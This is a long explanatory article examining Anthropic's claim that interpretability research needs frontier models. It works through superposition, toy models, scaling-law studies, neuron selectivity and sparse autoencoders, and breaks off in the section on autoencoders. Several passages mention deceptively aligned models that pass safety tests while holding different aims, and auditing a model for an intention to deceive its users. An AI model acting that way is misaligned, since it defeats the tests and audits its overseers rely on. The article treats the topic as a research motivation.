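# Anthropic's claim that interpretability research needs frontier models

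## What Anthropic claimed and what the claim rests on

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does from its internal workings. It is one of the main lines of safety work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), an essay explaining why the company exists, argues that safety researchers have to work on "frontier" AI systems, the most capable models at a given time. A footnote makes a stronger claim about interpretability and two other kinds of research, which is that Anthropic has to develop such systems itself.

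The claim is both an opinion about research and a justification for building frontier models. Anthropic builds very capable AI while warning that such AI could cause a catastrophe. If interpretability research needs frontier models, a company that cares about safety has a reason to build them. That reason is much weaker if researchers can do the same work on small models or on models that somebody else has already built.

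### Features, superposition and circuits

A language model is a neural network that uses a long series of arithmetic steps to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes for a particular input, and a neuron is one position in a layer's activations. A model's scale means its number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used to train it. People with internal access can read and change both weights and activations, while people who use a model through an API, a type of software interface, can only send inputs and receive outputs.

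*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process rather than writing a network's weights by hand, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer those mechanisms. By the paper's standard, researchers understand a network when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or serves another practical end such as better control. They break the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does and test the hypothesis, starting again if it fails. The mechanisms they find can be so strange that they are recognised only in retrospect, as when one small network learned to do a form of clock arithmetic using a Fourier transform, where a person would carry.

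Much of the difficulty lies in finding the right parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, and sometimes they work. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went through InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, neuron by neuron and found many that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. They proposed that such features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that each one corresponds to a direction. The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case where the mixture contains only that neuron. The team had seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors. In one, they set the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detector works, and the result closely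 imitated the original.

There is still no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property of the input that a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The second definition leaves out properties that humans don't yet understand, such as a chemical pattern that a protein-structure network might rely on but no chemist has noticed. They wrote with the third in mind, while admitting that it is slightly circular. That definition depends on scale, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks larger models are harder to interpret, because the large network it describes would be easier to interpret, with a neuron for each feature.

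InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons quickly make a network hard to analyze because the possible combinations of meanings multiply. Olah and colleagues noted that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively twenty-five connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

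The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and there are $d$ features to store, with $d$ larger than $m$. The activations are then a sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input and $w_i$ is its direction, a vector of length one. To read feature $j$ back, take the dot product with its direction:

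$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other features to the reading. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but an $m$-dimensional space can fit only $m$ such directions. The number that fit if they only need to be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $m$, so a network can hold many extra features with a little noise. The noise is low when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given input.

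Elhage and colleagues observed this in a small network that had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one of them picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's value. It picks up about −0.81 of the value of a feature two corners away, but a ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes that when nothing else is active.

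The team called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes superposition as an initial theory that may prove false. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Features can be at right angles to one another and still each involve several neurons, if the whole arrangement is rotated relative to the neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore speak of superposition only when feature directions overlap and a decoder of a stated type can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The type of decoder matters a lot. When two sparse features share one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best purely linear decoder never explains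 more than half the variance of each.

If superposition is the problem, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt at a remedy. It is a small network with two layers that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as

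$$x \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots,$$

where the $d_i$ are a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of too many dictionary entries at once. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains the penalty plainly: it discourages the autoencoder from merely copying its input. Researchers hope that each entry will line up with one feature of the model. They then look at the inputs that switch an entry on and try to describe what those have in common. Even a good description has limits, because, as Shi and colleagues stress, a feature that people can describe well in words need not be one that the network uses.

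An SAE is also specific to the model it was trained on. It learns its dictionary from the activations of one layer of that model, which an ordinary API does not expose.

Explaining a network requires identifying both its features and its circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues could follow the weights from wheel and window detectors to a car detector, and from simple curve detectors to better ones in the next layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) examined transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It used simplified versions with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and only attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. The two-layer versions contained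 what the paper named induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. For example, after "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, a second "Mrs" raises the odds of "Dalloway". In the small models, these heads could account for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text at hand without any change to the weights.

Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wrote that modern models were so complex that they had found it "most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models" and build up. They hoped to find patterns that others could later look for in bigger systems. Fifteen months later, Anthropic published its argument that interpretability research needs frontier models.

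### The essay of March 2023

Anthropic's case starts from the view that scientific progress is hard without close contact with the object of study, which in AI safety means training and testing actual models. The company gives theory a smaller role because, it says, there are too many possible systems and too many possible failures to sort through by theory alone. It notes, for example, that researchers long assumed for theoretical reasons that local minima (settings of the weights that no small adjustment improves) might stop neural networks from learning, while adversarial examples (inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to make large errors) came as something of a surprise.

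None of this shows that safety research needs frontier models, and Anthropic conceded the point. It did not believe that small, weak models were good enough for empirical safety research, though it granted that this was conceivable. Its most basic reason was that "large models are qualitatively different from smaller models", with changes that can be sudden and hard to predict. How sudden they are is disputed. Replying to a question under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the LessWrong version of the essay, Anthropic's side said that even abrupt changes tend to stretch over an order of magnitude in computation.

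Four more direct reasons follow in the essay:

- The most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level, and without access to such systems progress on them is "difficult or intractable".
- Many safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic named Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers by a written set of principles, and Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.
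- The worry concerns future models, so researchers have to learn how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody must produce compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only work with large models could do so.

Interpretability is not among these reasons, and they apply to it to varying degrees. Constitutional AI and Debate both need a model that can write a sensible criticism or argument, so a weak model is useless for them. Researchers can study the weights of a model without that ability, as the work on two-layer transformers shows. The need to see how things change with size does apply to interpretability, but it calls for a range of models, including small ones, and gives little indication of how large the largest must be. The points about danger and evidence also apply if researchers are looking for something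 like deception inside a model, as Anthropic was.

Anthropic acknowledged that if safety research requires large models, safety-minded people face a "difficult trade-off": their research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful groups studying systems far behind the frontier and would slow vital work. It also argued that research alone is not enough, and that somebody has to build an organisation able to put the latest safety results into real systems quickly. As a sign of restraint, it said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research and held back its release until the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. It also promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. The most common objection to the essay is that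 this reasoning gives companies a licence to race, which is a separate question from whether interpretability research needs frontier models.

Anthropic makes more of its interpretability argument in footnote 5 than anywhere in the main text. The footnote is attached to the sentence about needing an institution that can both work with large models and put safety first. In it, Anthropic says that "nominal" access to large models, such as an API, is not enough. For interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), it says "it's necessary to develop AI systems internally at Anthropic".

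The first half of that claim is hard to dispute for interpretability, since training an SAE or tracing a circuit requires activations or weights, and a text interface provides neither. The second half does not follow from the first, because researchers have options besides an API and a model of their own. They can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, or work under an agreement with the company that holds the weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think these options inadequate in 2023, but it gave none in the footnote.

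### Where interpretability comes in

In a later section of the essay, devoted to mechanistic interpretability, Anthropic calls it a "big, risky bet". The company hoped it would allow something like a "code review" of a model, in which auditors either find the unsafe parts or get strong guarantees that there are none. Anthropic wanted this because it expected other methods to produce models that pass even very hard safety tests. Such a model might be safe, or it might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves as the tests require while its real aims are different. The company thought that other approaches could hardly tell these two cases apart, and that interpretability might, with great difficulty.

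The essay's best link between interpretability and the frontier is one Anthropic did not spell out. The models that call for such an audit are the ones good enough to fool a hard test, and those will be capable models. Auditing a different, smaller model does not settle the matter. But this link concerns the use of interpretability, and it leaves open where researchers should develop their methods and who has to own the model being audited. Research on smaller models may still go a long way, as medical research on mice does.

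Anthropic's evidence that the bet might succeed came from models some way from the frontier. Before the company existed, some of its staff had found interpretable circuits in vision models (the InceptionV1 research). They had since extended the approach to small language models and found a mechanism, clearly induction heads, that seems to drive a significant fraction of in-context learning. Anthropic also mentioned progress on understanding how networks memorise. Even to study the dangers themselves, it planned to train unwanted properties into small models.

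Anthropic wrote that language models are large and complicated programs, and added in a parenthesis, its only mention of superposition, that superposition "only makes things harder". It did not argue that superposition gets worse or better in larger models, that it takes a new form which small models lack, or that the methods for undoing it would work only above a certain size. It did not mention sparse autoencoders.

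Anthropic's 2023 essay contains a general argument about safety research and scale, a footnote about access, and a section on interpretability that does not appeal to scale. The claim that interpretability *in particular* needs frontier models, because of what happens inside them, is a reconstruction. People easily read it back into the essay because Anthropic's interpretability team later applied sparse autoencoders to large models. The reconstruction is reasonable, since Anthropic included interpretability in the footnote's list and built a research programme consistent with the claim. But it relies on premises that Anthropic never wrote down, and those premises need evidence of their own.

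### The argument in five steps

Put together from the essay and from what interpretability would require, the argument has five steps.

| Step | What Anthropic wrote in 2023 | What the case for interpretability has to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models and their internals change in kind with scale | Large models are qualitatively different from small ones | The difference reaches features and circuits and does not stop at behaviour |
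| 2. Researchers must prove their methods on large models | Some methods, such as Constitutional AI and Debate, work only there | The same is true of tools like sparse autoencoders |
| 3. Some dangers exist only in capable models | The most serious concerns might arise only near human level | Researchers need the real danger to study, and an imitation in a weaker model will not do |
| 4. Reading internals requires a lab's own models | API access is too little, so Anthropic must develop systems itself | No other route to weights and activations is good enough |
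| 5. The gain outweighs the acceleration of AI | Staying far behind the frontier would slow vital research | Interpretability contributes enough of that gain to matter |

The weak point in step 1 is the inference from behaviour to internals. If a model of a certain size can suddenly do something that a smaller one could not, the machinery inside might be new in kind, or it might be more of the same machinery, slightly better connected. Induction heads show that new machinery can appear, since they need at least two attention layers and so a one-layer model has none. But they can appear in a two-layer model, which is about as far from the frontier as a language model gets.

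Step 2 depends only partly on step 1. Even if large models had exactly the same kinds of features and circuits as small ones, only a thousand times as many, a method that works in principle could still need too much compute or produce more results than anyone has time to read. Sharkey and colleagues raise the compute problem for sparse autoencoders, which typically have more parameters than the model layer they are used to study. These engineering problems are real and appear only in large models, but they are a much more modest reason for needing such models than a difference in the kinds of features and circuits would be.

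Any one of the first three steps, if true, gives researchers some reason to work with large or capable models, so refuting only the claim about internals does not defeat the argument. The conclusion also needs both of the last two steps. If step 4 fails, a safety organisation could study models that other people build. If step 5 fails, Anthropic might be right that interpretability needs frontier models and still be wrong to build them.

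### What "needs frontier models" can mean

In the essay, Anthropic switched between "frontier" systems, "large models" and "near-human-level systems", and also mentioned access in the footnote, though these are separate requirements.

A model's size depends on its parameters, data and computation. GPT-3, which Anthropic put at over 173 billion parameters, was a frontier model in 2020. It is still large but is no longer at the frontier. If what matters for interpretability is the number of features packed into a layer, or the effort of analyzing a large network, then an old large model may serve as well as a new one.

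In discussing high capability, the essay conflates a relative standard with an absolute one. "Frontier" is relative, since some model is always the most capable. "Near human level" is an absolute threshold, which other models cross after the best one does. A phenomenon that appears only above some threshold can therefore be studied at first only in frontier models, and later in models well behind them. Researchers then need a frontier model only to study the phenomenon early. The value of doing so depends on how long other models take to reach the threshold and on what could go wrong in the meantime.

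Internal access depends on the researcher's position, not on how good the model is. A student with a laptop has complete internal access to a two-layer transformer, while an outside expert may have none to the best model in the world. Footnote 5 is about the need for internal access, which matters more for interpretability than for almost any other safety research, but this need alone doesn't support the claim that the research requires large or capable models.

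Only someone who needs all three together now has to work inside a frontier lab. People often quote a finding that supports one of them as if it supported the others.

"Needs" is also ambiguous. Frontier models are necessary for a piece of research if nobody could have established its main result without them. They are helpful if they made the result stronger, cheaper or more realistic. Anthropic used *necessary* in its headline claim and again in the footnote, though it hedged some of the reasons in between with "might" and "difficult or intractable". *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 study of published safety research, uses the same distinction in its scoring. It counts a paper as "frontier-dependent" only if the central result required some ability, behaviour or access found only at the frontier, and as "capability-assisted" if better models strengthened work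 whose core also held up below the frontier. Using a frontier model is not enough for the higher score. That is the right way to count, because researchers at a frontier lab will naturally use their lab's model whether they need it or not.

Nobody at Anthropic claimed that access to frontier models is sufficient for understanding them, and the company's early work shows why. Elhage and colleagues had every weight of their tiny transformers, but they lacked a method for understanding MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that sit between the attention layers in a normal transformer. They reported much less success with these layers and left them out of most of the paper.

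Two other statements from frontier labs often appear beside Anthropic's, and both are weaker than they look. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, that it is a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This describes one company's experience, which is equally consistent with capable models being necessary, with their being merely helpful, or with OpenAI's safety researchers mostly using the models OpenAI was building. Altman did not mention interpretability, and he gave no counterpart to footnote 5.

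The other statement is *The Checklist*, published in September 2024 by Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic. It gave his own best guess at what the company would have to get right. He said that nothing in it was a firm commitment and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He wrote that Anthropic's ability to do its safety work "depends in large part" on access to frontier technology. Subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints, he considered staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority for the period before AI could replace people in remote work. His argument relies somewhat less than the 2023 essay on what small models cannot show and more on Anthropic's own position. He argued that if the company ran short of computing power or missed a major shift in methods, it would lose most of its chance to contribute.

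Bowman also called interpretability one of Anthropic's main distinguishing bets, and expected a deep effort to yield "near-uniquely valuable" evidence about safety. He thought major successes could supply some of the firmest parts of a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe to use. But he discussed the frontier and interpretability under separate headings, and did not base his argument for either on the other. He also thought a best-case result from interpretability was unlikely, and planned for safety cases that would also have to rely on other research.

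## Whether superposition changes as models grow

The first step of the argument requires large models to differ in kind from small ones internally, and a difference in superposition would matter most to interpretability. If features crowd together more tightly as models grow, methods that separate them in a small model might fail in a large one, but if the crowding eases, the largest models could be the easiest to interpret. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale, stay a constant fraction of the features a model represents, or increase. Their toy model shows what the answer depends on.

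### What decides whether a feature gets its own dimension

The toy network takes a list $x$ of $d$ feature strengths, squeezes it into $m$ dimensions and tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is $w_i$, the direction that stands for feature $i$, and $b$ holds one constant per feature, called a bias. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

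$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much a real model would gain from getting that feature right. The researchers make up the features, so they know what the network ought to contain. Nobody knows that for a language model.

The effect of sparsity is easiest to see on inputs where exactly one feature is on, at strength 1. The loss from those inputs is

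$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(|w_i|^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_j)^2.$$

The sum on the left is the loss from representing a feature badly or not at all. The sum on the right is the loss from interference, when feature $i$ makes an absent feature $j$ look present. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds to the loss, and storing more than $m$ features never lowers it. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is on. Superposition relies on this condition, which fails when features are dense because several are then usually on at once and interfere with each other.

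The network can therefore drop a feature, give it its own dimension, or make it share one. To see what determines the outcome, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and a single dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of one. Only sparse features shared the dimension, by pointing in opposite directions, which made them cancel each other whenever both were on. The best solution switched abruptly as sparsity and importance changed. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly with the biases left out and found that part of the boundary between solutions is actually smooth.

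The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how the ReLU and the bias work together. With directions of length one and no bias, the ReLU removes the negative readings, but when one feature is at full strength, its two neighbours still read 0.31 although they are absent. A bias of −0.31 would bring those readings to 0 but would also lower the active feature's reading to 0.69. Longer directions can correct this. With a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of about −0.45, the active feature reads 1 and the other four read 0, but a feature at half strength then reads 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks ended up in between, with a slight negative bias and directions slightly longer than one.

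None of this helps much when features are on at the same time. With unit directions and no bias, two non-neighbouring features that are both fully on each read about 0.19 instead of 1. If each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, two or more are on together in about 8% of inputs, which is rare enough to be tolerable, but that rises to 81% if each is absent only half the time.

### What more dimensions do

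Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on 400 equally important features and found that the number of features stored per dimension depended on sparsity and hardly at all on the model's size. Doubling the dimensions therefore doubled the number of features learned. If real models behaved like this, a researcher would not need a wide model to study superposition.

But the result assumes an unlimited number of equally sparse features. A larger language model probably adds features that are rarer than those a smaller one has, and rarer features are sparser, so they pack more tightly. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models contain information about several of them, though their names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They also noted that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where the features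 are more specific and so presumably rarer.

How tightly can features pack? The exponential growth in nearly perpendicular directions suggests almost unlimited room, but a network also has to cope with several features being on at once. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. At a fixed sparsity, it limits the number of recoverable features to roughly

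$$d \lesssim C\,\frac{m}{(1-S)\,\log\frac{1}{1-S}}$$

for some constant $C$. This grows only in proportion to $m$. Sparsity has a much larger effect: the fraction multiplying $C$ is about 22 per dimension when features are absent 99% of the time, and about 145 when they are absent 99.9% of the time. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how directly the bound applies even to their toy network.

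How accurately a feature can be read from a layer depends less on how many other features the layer stores than on how many are active at the same time. If feature directions are random in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap of any two averages $1/m$, so $k$ other features at full strength add noise of typical size $\sqrt{k/m}$ to the reading. Forty active features produce noise of about 0.2 in a layer with 1,000 dimensions and about 0.1 in a layer with 4,000. A wider layer is therefore less noisy unless the number of features active on each input grows as fast as the width, which can't be determined from a toy model.

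### Superposition and the loss of larger models

The loss of a real model, meaning the error in its predictions, is one indirect measure of interference. Loss falls as a power of model size, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important part of the reason.

They reused the toy model with 10,240 features, made some features much more frequent than others, and varied the width $m$ from 8 to 1,024. They also found that they could control the amount of superposition without changing the data, by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights. Weight decay suppresses superposition, and a reversed version that pushes every direction towards length one encourages it.

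When superposition is weak, the network stores roughly the $m$ most frequent features and drops the rest, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the $i$-th most frequent feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, that total falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. The exponent depends only on the data, and if the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

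When superposition is strong, the network stores everything and the loss comes from overlap. The average squared overlap of $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions cannot be smaller than

$$\kappa^2 = \frac{d-m}{m\,(d-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $d$ is much larger than $m$. (For the pentagon the formula gives 3/8, which is exactly the average of its squared overlaps.) Since the toy loss is a squared error, it should fall as $1/m$ too: double the width and you halve the loss. The frequencies of the features hardly enter into it. In the large toy networks, three very different frequency curves gave exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The rule broke down when frequencies fell off very steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, and the loss then fell faster. Liu and colleagues observed that change but could not derive where it sets in.

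They then tested the prediction on four families of open-weight language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated every token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's last matrix, which turns activations into predictions. There were far more tokens than dimensions, yet every token had a direction of substantial length, so by the toy model's standard these models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/m$. Across four collections of text, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

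These exponents are a little below 1, which is impressively close for a theory this simple. The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so it doesn't show that training arranged the tokens in any particular way. Liu and colleagues also called the data "quite noisy" and fitted no line to them. Tokens are convenient features because their number is fixed in advance, but the number of concepts in a model's middle layers may well grow with the model, and the last matrix gives no information about those concepts.

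Depth could also explain part of the result. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and some of their loss must come from how the layers process text. Liu and colleagues could not separate this loss from the loss due to crowding. They argued that the two are probably similar in size in the models they tested, because developers choose depth and width together. They noted that developers have mostly added depth above 70 billion parameters, and expected the layers' share of the loss to become important there.

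*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, extended the idea from size to training time. In its experiments, a small "student" network learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" that scales each of 1,024 features by a set amount. A student with room for every feature learned them one after another, the most frequent first. The researchers derived the exponent for that case. If frequencies fall as $1/i^a$ and the teacher's scaling as $1/i^b$, the loss falls with time $t$ as $t^{-(a+2b-1)/a}$. For $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, that is a very slow $t^{-0.09}$. A student with at most half as many dimensions as features learned them all in parallel, and in the middle of training its loss fell as roughly $1/t$ whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

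Chen and colleagues observed this exponent but could not derive it. Their simplified linear analysis explains why learning speeds up, but the exponent is 1 only with the ReLU and the bias in place. The student also used fixed random directions, whereas a real model learns its own. The result is therefore a reason to expect regular behaviour under superposition, but it is weak evidence about what a frontier model contains.

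### Cleaner neurons in a growing crowd

Looking at individual neurons is a more direct way to see whether crowding eases. If larger models had spare room, more of their neurons should be monosemantic. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found that a minority of neurons become more monosemantic as models grow, while something like the opposite happens in the rest.

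The researchers call this minority Rosetta neurons, which respond alike in independently trained models. To find them, they ran the same set of about ten million tokens through two language models of similar size and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. The language models came from the same four families that Liu and colleagues used and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. A separate analysis covered vision models of up to 5 billion parameters.

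The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to about 2 million. Over that fiftyfold increase, these exponents mean 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, while their share of all neurons falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was. The matching procedure alone doesn't create this pattern. When the researchers scrambled the inputs, so that they were comparing the two models' responses to different text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained and the trend disappeared.

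To measure selectivity in the Pythia models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary. They used excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values stand far apart from the rest, to check whether a neuron promotes a small set of tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons, while for all other neurons it declined and stayed near zero. In the vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron showed one coherent thing. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

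Some Rosetta neurons are very selective. One in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means finding all the JavaScript and nothing else. Another neuron that activates on JavaScript but has no match in other models scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection.

The researchers explain the split as a matter of budgeting. Suppose a network of $N$ neurons has a total amount of "cleanness" to hand out that is proportional to $N$, and that the $r$-th most important feature has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Giving that feature cleanness $s_r$ is worth $r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)$, where the logarithm reflects the fact that cleaning up an already clean neuron gains little. The best allocation is

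$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for every less important feature, with the cutoff $r_0$ growing as $N^{1/\beta}$. In a larger network the cutoff moves outward, so more features get a clean neuron, and features that already had one get a cleaner one. Because $N^{1/\beta}$ grows more slowly than $N$, the rest of the network grows faster still. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

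A similar split had appeared in a toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values for 100 features with 40 neurons. At moderate sparsity, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons, while the less important ones shared neurons. But the budgeting model isn't evidence that superposition persists in very large models, because it assumes that there are more features than neurons at every size.

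The measurements also have problems. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron can look monosemantic at its strongest activations but respond to unrelated things at lower levels, which a test based on the top 20 images will miss. The kurtosis test could miss a neuron that represents a single abstract concept without promoting any particular tokens. There may also be a selection effect. If Rosetta neurons are a shrinking group of the most monosemantic neurons, their average monosemanticity could rise even if no individual neuron's did. But that alone would also slightly raise the average of the remaining neurons, and Dravid and colleagues found that it fell. They present their results as relative trends across populations of neurons, and the results seem fairly reliable at that level.

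So a larger model has more neurons that a person can read directly, but they leave a larger part of the network unexplained. That part may still be readable, because a feature spread over many neurons can still have a clean direction in the model's activations, and sparse autoencoders look for such directions.

### How far the trends can be extended

The first step of the argument therefore looks weaker for superposition than Anthropic's phrase "qualitatively different" suggests. Interference and neuron selectivity change with scale, but they follow curves that university researchers measured on public models, and there is little reason to build a frontier model to study a property that follows a known curve. Anthropic's own researchers still find small networks useful for such questions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used toy models to study the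 traces that superposition leaves in a network's weights. They consider these traces a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole rather than one output at a time.

Forecasting the next model is harder than fitting a curve through existing ones, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real forecast. Their company, Guide Labs, trains language models with a built-in layer of human-understandable concepts, using an automated system to label the training text with them. From small models, they predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 nats (the usual unit of loss). They also predicted three of its four interpretability scores within tight bounds, while the fourth followed the forecast less closely. Representations became more disentangled as the models grew. The result is encouraging for extrapolation,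 but these models were trained to be interpretable, and ordinary frontier models are not.

Extrapolation would fail most simply if larger models grew differently from smaller ones. A law about width gives little guidance when developers mainly add layers. Extrapolation could also fail if model designs changed. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large models in which only some blocks of neurons are active for each input. Liu and colleagues, however, recommend designs that encourage superposition, because it makes small models perform better. If developers take that advice, new models could have more superposition than any curve fitted to earlier models would predict.

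Dravid and colleagues also used only language models that had not gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers of frontier models work heavily on those stages, and the researchers list how post-training alters Rosetta neurons as an open question. This is a reason to study post-trained models, but these don't have to be frontier models, since many open-weight models are post-trained.

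The most important limit of these laws for safety is that they describe averages. In the toy model, the number of stored features grows smoothly with width, but whether or how the model stores a single feature can change abruptly at a threshold. Elhage and colleagues could calculate these thresholds because they had set each feature's importance and sparsity themselves. Those values are unknown for real models, and they suggested estimating them by training models of varying sizes and comparing the results. An auditor cannot tell from the average overlap of a model's features, or the share of its neurons that are clean, whether it represents, say, the intention to deceive its users, so someone has to look inside that model.

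Checking whether the curves still hold for frontier models takes much less work. Liu and colleagues' overlap measurement uses only the last matrix of a trained model, so any lab could repeat it on its newest model and publish the result without revealing the weights.

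## Whether sparse autoencoders had to be tried on production models

The second step of the argument is that researchers must prove their methods on large models. Sparse autoencoders are probably the best test of this claim, because labs moved from trying them on a toy model to trying them on commercial models in under a year. Anthropic reported in October 2023 that the method worked on a tiny language model. By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained autoencoders on much larger models. By March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had made the method a lower priority.

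### What the training rewards

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into strengths $a_i$, and its decoder uses them to build the copy $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$ from a dictionary of directions $d_i$. Each strength is

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the pattern that switches the entry on and $c_i$ is a bias. A negative bias works as a threshold: the entry stays at zero unless $x$ matches the pattern well enough.

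Training adjusts the patterns, directions and biases to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the copying error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on active entries. Anthropic used this version on its production model. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the copy.

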